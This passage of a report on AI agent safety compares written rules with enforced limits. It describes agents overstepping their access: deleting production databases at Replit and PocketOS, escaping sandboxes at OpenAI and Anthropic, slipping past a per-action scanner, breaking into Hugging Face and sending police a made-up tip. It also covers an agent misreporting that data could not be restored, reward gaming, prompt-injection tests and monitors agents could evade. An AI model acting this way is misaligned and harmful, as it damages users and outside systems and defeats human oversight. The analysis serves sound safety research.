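Gamage concludes that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. One proposed reason is that a model told to include an incident number sees it in its earlier replies and copies it, while a model told to avoid bullet points has nothing to copy. An agent could therefore keep producing all the required audit messages after it has stopped following a safety rule.

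The results for individual rules are more mixed. They are available for only four of the models, and one of those, Google's Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. Even Mistral's model followed the ban on first-person wording. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 often left out the fixed marker required at the end of each reply, so models can break requirements too.

All eight rules concern formatting, and nobody knows whether models stop following "never publish a password" at the same rate as "never use bullet points". The models also received the rules once in a file, whereas Claude Code loads a project's instructions at the start of every session. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model. A policy gate applies the same rule at turn 25 as at turn 5, so this repetition is unnecessary.

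### Forbidding a tool and removing it

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one. The agents could use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. In each of 200 tasks, a request encouraged an agent to use a tool that its role did not permit. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told a data-analysis agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

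Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions: with no guidance, with a written list of permitted tools and an instruction to use only those, and with the forbidden tools already removed from the set available to it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Written list | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
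| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list cut violations by more than 90% for Llama and by less than 25% for Qwen. Removing the tools cut violations to zero by design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software won't run. The filter typically took about 1.5 milliseconds.

In Uppala's experiment, the range of 48.5–68.5% comes from models given no guidance, and the figures for written rules are 4–37%. Two descriptions of the study can make written rules look worse than these results support. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a paper on controlling agents' access to shared business data, attributes the higher range to "prompt-only control". Uppala's own abstract also suggests that the models had received instructions.

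Even those rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test where they could decline, Haiku made no call for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. Llama, given the same kind of written list, declined only 13. The forced choice may therefore explain Haiku's 11.5% better than disobedience does, but it is a weaker explanation for Llama's rate.

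Removing tools also changed success rates on ordinary tasks. Compared with the written list, it raised Llama's rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The filter blocked no permitted calls, so the models must have chosen differently when they were given a shorter list.

### What an enforced limit leaves open

An enforced limit prevents only the failures it covers. If the agent in Uppala's example had been a payments agent, its permitted list would have included the refund tool, and the filter would not have protected against the false claim of authority.

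Lee and Lee found a similar gap when they tried to keep confidential data from a model. With written instructions, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases, since an instruction removes nothing from the data. When software removed those fields first, none of them reached the model. But in seven further cases the confidential information was outside those fields, and the software let it through every time. This could happen if a price from a protected "price" field also appeared in a free-text note.

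Their results also show that enforcing the wrong limit may achieve nothing. In tests with adversarial requests, protected data leaked in 56 of 219 trials with written instructions and in 54 of 219 with tool filtering. The filter presumably made no difference because the data came through tools the agent was allowed to use.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a check outside the model that allowed deletions only within one folder. Malicious instructions led the agents to attempt 83 deletions outside that folder, and the check blocked them all. In 34 of these attempts, the agent used a shortcut inside the permitted folder that led out of it. A simpler check that looked only at the written path would have allowed those 34.

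When the malicious instruction named a file inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials. The check could verify that the agent was allowed to delete the file, but not that the user wanted it deleted.

Leong published the study in August 2026 and corrected it in October, warning readers not to cite the first version for its main results. The corrected figures come from a test of whether the software worked as designed, not whether it could resist a determined attacker. They are more useful for showing what such a check does and doesn't cover than for measuring how strong it is.

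Written rules are still useful inside that boundary. A rule such as "Don't delete files my colleague is still using" is hard to turn into code, but an agent that usually follows it is better than one that was never given it.

### Replit: a code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was partway through a 12-day experiment with the coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on further changes, but the agent deleted his production database. The Stack quotes Lemkin asking how anyone could use the product if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

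Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post reproduced by NDTV and said it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. Masad said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. A user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on recoverable data, so people need a way to check their backups without asking the agent.

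The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which could still change the live database while doing development work. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its restore system and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit also promised to enforce code freezes. Separate databases would have prevented this deletion even if the agent ignored the freeze.

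### Amazon: an agent with too much access

Accounts differ more about a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Standard reports that the Financial Times described at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

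Amazon attributes the December event to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It denies that a second event affected AWS.

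The two explanations of the December event are compatible, because a person can set a role's permissions too broadly and an agent can then use them to delete something. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro chose the deletion, and no public log shows whether it did. Under either explanation, narrower permissions would probably have prevented the interruption.

Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of news coverage, says that the agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve a change but had its operator's wider permissions. If so, Amazon already had an approval rule, and the agent's permissions let it bypass the rule.

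Amazon says it has since added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". In March, after further reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Both statements can be true, because the peer review requirement could apply to everyone, whether or not they use AI.

In the same statement, Amazon said that only one of the recent shopping-site incidents had involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. No limit on the tool's actions would have prevented this, because a person made the change. Amazon also said its systems had let the error spread further than they should have, which can happen whether a person or an AI agent makes the mistake.

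Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, doubts Amazon's account and describes its public responses as a shift from "informing" to "coping". But he is interpreting Amazon's statements as an outsider and offers no new evidence about the outage. Amazon has not published figures on whether peer review has reduced failures or how long it delays engineers.

### PocketOS: a password with too much power

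PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had destroyed the company's production database and backups in a single action. He says the agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token allowed far more than he had realised.

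The AI Incident Database, a public record of failures involving AI, dates the incident to 24 April. It also describes an access token with broad permissions, which the agent used to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the affected database.

Railway's account does not contradict this. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, includes the deletion command and notes that it carried valid credentials. The server treated it as an ordinary customer request.

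But Railway also found a gap in its own service. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a program that sent the same request directly deleted the volume immediately, "with no way to undo it". Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data and now applies the 48-hour delay to direct requests too.

Several limits could have prevented or reduced the damage. A token restricted to the staging environment would have made the deletion impossible. A sandbox that blocked unfamiliar destinations might have stopped the request, unless the agent's normal work also needed access to Railway. Backups stored somewhere else would have survived. Railway's new delay would have let Crane undo the deletion immediately, though it would not have stopped it.

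### What the three cases have in common

| | Access the agent did not need | Limit added afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The production database, during development work | Separate development and production databases, better restore tools | Data recovered |
| Amazon | A role with overly broad permissions | Peer review for production access | Interruption to one service; the reported length was 13 hours |
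| PocketOS | A token that could delete production storage | 48-hour delay on deletions by programs | Data recovered after disruption to customers |

In each case, the agent had more access than its job required, and the company responded with a change outside the model rather than relying only on better instructions. At Replit, and possibly at Amazon, an existing rule should have prevented the damage, but the agent's access let it act anyway.

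The permissions and the deletion command are better evidence of what needed fixing than the agents' own explanations. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and Crane published what he called a written confession from his agent. But a model's account of its mistake can be convincing without giving the real cause.

These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often agents with too much access do no harm, or how often narrow permissions prevent a disaster. Much of the detail also comes from people with a stake in who gets blamed.

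### How often failures happen

In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, about 87% fewer. Auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, so their agents may have more opportunities to do damage. If dangerous commands rose in proportion, auto mode would still let through about 84% fewer than manual approval.

That is probably too optimistic for everyday work, where dangerous actions are harder to recognise. The review of real sessions found a reduction of about 62%, but only among flagged sessions. Both results favour the classifier over ordinary manual approval, but they come from the company that sells it, and considerable doubt remains about the size of the benefit.

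Written rules can also make failures much rarer, though the effect varies by model. In Uppala's 200 tasks, Llama chose a forbidden tool 132 times with no guidance and only 8 times with a written list, while Qwen's count fell only from 97 to 74. A team would therefore need to test its own model, and test again when it changes models.

Failure rates also depend on what researchers count. In one set of 14,294 trials, Leong tested whether models would delete files from a protected folder. The average failure rate in those trials was 1.2% under the scoring rule chosen in advance, 12.9% when attempts to delete a larger folder containing the protected one also counted, and 20.2% when every attempted deletion counted.

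### How bad failures are

A classifier makes failures rarer but doesn't reduce the damage from an action it allows. Delayed deletion gives people time to reverse an agent's mistakes, though the agent can make just as many of them.

Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful deletions, and each would take 200 hours to repair. The company could add a classifier that blocks 89 of them, or a 48-hour delay that cuts the repair to two hours if someone notices the deletion in time.

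| Limits | Repair time if staff notice every deletion within 48 hours | Repair time if they miss one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Classifier | 2,200 hours | 2,200 hours |
| Delay | 200 hours | 2,180 hours |
| Both | 22 hours | About 240 hours |

The delay works much better than the classifier if staff notice every deletion, but only about as well if they miss one in ten. Using both works best in either case, because the classifier reduces the number of deletions and the delay reduces the damage from most of the rest.

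Preventing data leaks requires limits on what an agent can read and where it can send data. A delay on deletions does not prevent leaks, which nobody can reverse.

Limits that make failures less severe often add little working time. An agent can write code just as quickly when its test database is separate from the live one, and a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion doesn't have to delay its next step. Peer review does make someone wait, but as Amazon describes it, this happens when a person needs production access, not each time an agent runs a command.

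## What the 2026 containment failures cost the AI laboratories

AI laboratories find it harder to contain agents than most companies do. They run models that have not finished their safety training, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off, and some of their tests have the models break into computers. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic bypassed their limits several times, and both companies stopped some of their research in response. These cases matter to the argument for firm boundaries because an agent can safely work unsupervised only inside a boundary that holds.

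### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, but this one often looked for a way around them.

In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on told entrants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, the model got past a scanner that had blocked its attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The scanner checked actions one at a time,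 so it missed the combined effect of a series of actions.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

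Limited access resumed several weeks before July 20. OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted, but it probably took little time away from research because it affected one model in limited use. The new safeguards also interrupted work after the model returned, because OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious. It has since adjusted them to interrupt less.

### The attack on Hugging Face

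A day later, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. Several of its models had been taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems. A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named.

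The isolation between the test environment and a shared internal service failed. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected use of that service to May, when agents communicated with one another through it. In early July, agents compromised the service and caused an outage. The attack on Hugging Face followed, through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs.

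OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes what stopped:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each job separately.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
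- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total in days or dollars. On August 18, it had still not moved many jobs involving its model Astra to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety research first, so work to make its models more capable was presumably delayed more.

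### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside evaluator's test environment, so the models had not needed to break out of a sandbox. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

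The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Preventing those actions would have required limiting what the model could do once connected, rather than sealing the sandbox better.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. By August 31, the evaluations were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments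 remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

The evaluations resumed under stricter rules. They run without internet access by default, and someone must confirm this before each one begins. Outside evaluators should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test. During Anthropic's own tests, a classifier blocks apparent escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

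Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions this alongside the pauses, but the move began in early April, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers moved too, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

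If all 150 engineers spent 12 weeks on this prevention work, it took Anthropic about 35 years of engineering time. Because that time went to prevention, it should not count as time lost to the July incidents. The work failed to prevent them because it had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

### OpenAI's second pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident but halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, stopping more of its work than it had in the two-week pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on October 1, 11 days after they stopped.

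During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this move as one of several layers of isolation.

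One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in popular web software. Brotli's developers had fixed it in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so keeping every component up to date would not have protected OpenAI. OpenAI's testing also helped other companies that use Brotli, so some of the time spent on the pause was useful.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, after a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

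Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether 11 days was long enough. After the August announcement, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the laboratories will take that time.

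### Claude on live websites

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own web-reading tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

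In these cases, the models were allowed to use the web but crossed narrower limits. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

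Anthropic has now cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. These changes may cause little delay, but they make some tests less informative, because a model may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in a test, which is a good sign, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

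### Which delays came from weak containment

Some of the year's delays were unrelated to containment failures. The table excludes those that Anthropic later adopted as part of its call for a slower pace.

| What stopped or changed | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | Weak containment and the model's behaviour |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Weak containment |
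| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until August 28 | Weak containment and concern about new models |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Weak containment |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model's test results |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Resumed by August 31 | Weak containment |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Weak containment |
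| Anthropic's changes to its training environments | About a month, from April | Faulty training tasks |

OpenAI's largest run is the hardest to classify. On August 7, the company decided that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical, and it tightened its requirements for running the model. It held the large run while it tested its safeguards and its models' behaviour. A run with a less capable model might have resumed sooner in the same environment. OpenAI has not said when the large run would otherwise have started, so the total delay is unknown.

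Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Even a perfect sandbox at OpenAI would not have made the model fit for customers.

In February, Anthropic undid three days of a training run after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. By spring, its teams were producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and some tasks rewarded cheating or did not work. In April, the company therefore froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The freeze lasted longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, but it covered only changes to the tasks, not all training.

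OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, about a third of the 72 days between its disclosure on July 21 and the restart on October 1, or 7% of a full year. Other work continued, particularly during the first pause, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI lost 7% of its annual research.

### The running cost of strict security

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. Inference means running a model rather than training it. The first stage of monitoring inspects the model's internal activity for every token the model produces and passes anything suspicious to systems that use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The 20% is an average, and the share varies substantially between jobs.

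The effect on research depends on how much of the company's computing needs monitoring. If total computing were fixed, monitoring all of the original work would leave 1/1.2, or 83%, of the computing for that work, and monitoring half of it would leave 91%. These figures assume that the company cuts all its work by the same proportion. Research would probably slow by less, because it also depends on people's ideas and time.

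Under the same assumptions, monitoring can use more computing than it saves by preventing pauses. A complete halt of 25 days wastes about 7% of a year's computing, and monitoring uses more than that once it covers about 37% of the original work. The main reasons to monitor are therefore to prevent harm to outsiders and avoid much longer pauses. Keeping a sandbox offline uses far less computing, but someone has to build offline versions of the software and websites that agents need.

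Monitoring also has to be fast enough. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to its August post, while Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic. Either way, an agent could keep running for up to an hour after detection, as long as the long-running model took to find a weakness in its sandbox. Anthropic's classifier can block an action before it runs, but that adds a check to the agent's work and makes false alarms more disruptive.

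### Whether earlier limits would have saved time

The events before the attack on Hugging Face suggest that OpenAI should have acted sooner. If it had isolated or removed the shared service after the trouble in May, it would probably have prevented the attack, even though the agents used a different flaw in July. It has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Doing so earlier would have taken similar engineering work, but OpenAI could have scheduled it around its research instead of stopping many jobs at once. It might also have spent less time on the aftermath. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing the agents' records.

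The argument is even stronger for Anthropic's July incidents, where someone could have checked the network settings before each test. The check might take minutes, and skipping it contributed to weeks of disruption.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that its April freeze helped too. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic suspects that its work on training tasks prevented more severe incidents, though a simulation can't show how many.

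But early limits save time only if they cover the next failure. Anthropic overlooked outside evaluations in its spring security effort, and OpenAI's two weeks of hardening did not prevent the configuration error in September. That incident does seem to have done less damage, perhaps because OpenAI's defences had improved by then.

These cases can't show how much time earlier limits would have saved, because nobody ran a comparable laboratory with stricter limits over the same months. As with the failures in deployed products, the public record leaves out uneventful runs and comes mostly from those involved. METR may provide a better account of Anthropic's incidents, because its agreement with the company gives it wide access to staff and records for an initial eight weeks.

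### Whether stronger agents outgrow every boundary

The opposite reading is that hardening delays escapes only briefly, because a stronger agent will eventually find a way out. OpenAI's long-running model escaped from a sandbox that had held earlier models partly because those models stopped trying. During the second pause, test agents found ways out of environments that OpenAI had already strengthened. OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

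More capable models do not explain every failure. A much weaker model could have used the open connection in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's September incident also began with a configuration error. Anthropic used automated monitors to search transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking its sandbox to reach outside systems, although models did use various misconfigurations. The monitors may have missed something.

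Stronger agents can also help defenders by finding flaws before another agent does. This helps most if defenders can fix flaws faster than new software introduces them. Removing a connection is more durable than patching every weakness in it, which is a good reason to train models offline.

OpenAI now aims for a design in which no single compromised program gives an agent access to the internet. If a sandbox and a monitor each failed once in 100 attempts, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But METR and Redwood found that an agent could hide its actions from a monitor, and such an agent has much better odds of getting past both. The layers protect against a strong agent only if it can't disable one of them from inside another.

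A boundary that needs constant repair can still be worth having, but testing it takes up a larger share of a laboratory's time when the laboratory produces models more often. If every new model required an 11-day pause like OpenAI's, a laboratory that produced one every six months would lose about 6% of its time, and one that produced a model every two months would lose about 18%. A laboratory could avoid the pauses by testing while training continued, but it would then be training each new model inside a boundary it had not finished testing.

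## How to test the claim

The benchmark tests of access limits counted both finished tasks and successful attacks, but no developers took part, so the results can't show how a limit affects a working day. The studies of working time followed developers, but most did not measure harm. A better test would keep the agent, the tasks, and the budget of time and money the same, change only the limit, and measure both the finished work and the damage.

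Other differences in the set-up can easily matter more than the limit. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, varying the model, the time allowed and the information the agent received, among other things. The information had a larger effect than the model or the time. If a sandboxed agent gets a page of advice about its environment and an unrestricted agent gets none, researchers may measure the effect of the advice instead of the sandbox.

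Wiedmann and colleagues also found that extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. How much a limit hurts performance could likewise depend on the time allowed. A classifier that adds ten minutes to a job may do no harm under a generous deadline but make the agent miss a tight one, so the test should allow as much time as ordinary work does.

### Benchmarks and paired tests

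The cheapest design runs an agent on a benchmark and adds one limit at a time. Jing compared eight versions of a system, but only two of the steps between them added a single limit. One added a sandbox, and the other added a check that a file had not changed since its approval. With that check, the system blocked 90.3% of altered or reused approvals, up from 61.3%, but the share of disguised commands it blocked did not change. The other steps changed several features at once, so Jing does not credit the improvement to any one of them.

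A paired test runs the same action under two conditions. Jing ran 88 commands both with and without a sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it, and none ran only with it. If the sandbox made no difference, each of those 45 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 45 going the same way would be less than one in ten trillion. This calculation, called McNemar's test, ignores the 43 commands that had the same result both times.

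A paired test needs few trials because both conditions face equally difficult actions. Anthropic's researchers used one when they gave the same planted command to a tester and to the classifier. But a paired test measures only the decision, not whether an agent finds another way to proceed after a refusal or how much work it finishes in a day.

### Assigning limits at random

To measure how limits affect people, researchers can randomly assign participants to work under different limits. Yan (2026) did this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

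The first group decided on each action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Person approves everything | Model screens first | Person sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
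| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people least, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the person, so the middle column doesn't measure a classifier's judgement.

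Yan was right to measure harm, necessary work and the person's total time. But 18 actions are probably too few to cause approval fatigue, and participants had no money or data of their own at stake. After the random assignment, Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, which makes that group harder to compare with the others.

Companies can randomise on a larger scale by introducing a limit to a few teams at a time, in random order. Researchers then compare each team with its own earlier work and with teams that are still waiting. A new model that arrives halfway through affects both groups, so it need not spoil the comparison. This design can run for months, long enough to see review queues grow and users gradually give a sandboxed agent more access. Its main weakness is that teams share code and habits, so a limit on one team can affect another.

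### METR's trial of AI-assisted developers

The best model for a trial with developers comes from METR, one of the organisations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

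Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is a poor guide to current agents, but the study's design is still useful.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Counting lines of code instead would have wrongly suggested a gain, because developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. Tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust the difference in time, which was 34% before the adjustment.

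They also labelled screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds and found that developers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI output. A trial of permission prompts could use such recordings to measure how much of their time people and agents spend waiting for each other, a figure that otherwise must be assumed in the waiting argument.

Researchers can instead give every developer the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues did this with 96 Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) and estimated that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. With a shared task, no one gets harder work by chance, but a single task can't represent a developer's whole job.

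### Why METR's follow-up was harder to interpret

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's task time.

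The main difficulty was that developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. More of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. METR believes the true time saving is larger than its estimates, but calls the data "very weak evidence" of how much larger.

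Selection probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

A trial of limits could be biased for or against them. Developers who leave agents running overnight in bypass mode might withhold those jobs from the trial rather than risk having to answer permission prompts. The trial would then underestimate how much prompts slow development. Developers with access to production systems might refuse to work without limits, and the trial would then underestimate the harm that limits prevent.

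METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and fixed tasks, which would leave developers less room to choose. It could also assign each developer to one condition for the whole trial. That would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

Developers who run several agents at once can't easily report how long one task took, because they often work on something else while an agent is busy. A trial of limits on agents should therefore count the work each developer finishes in a fixed period.

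Asking developers directly would be quicker but less reliable. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. At about the time of the earlier date, METR's first trial was finding a slowdown among a different group. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

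### How many sessions a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial for 5% significance and 80% power. This means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the failure rate is p₁ without a limit and p₂ with it, each arm of the trial needs about this many sessions:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

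The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If a limit halves the rate of serious failures from 0.1% of sessions to 0.05%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.0015 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so each arm needs about 47,000 sessions.

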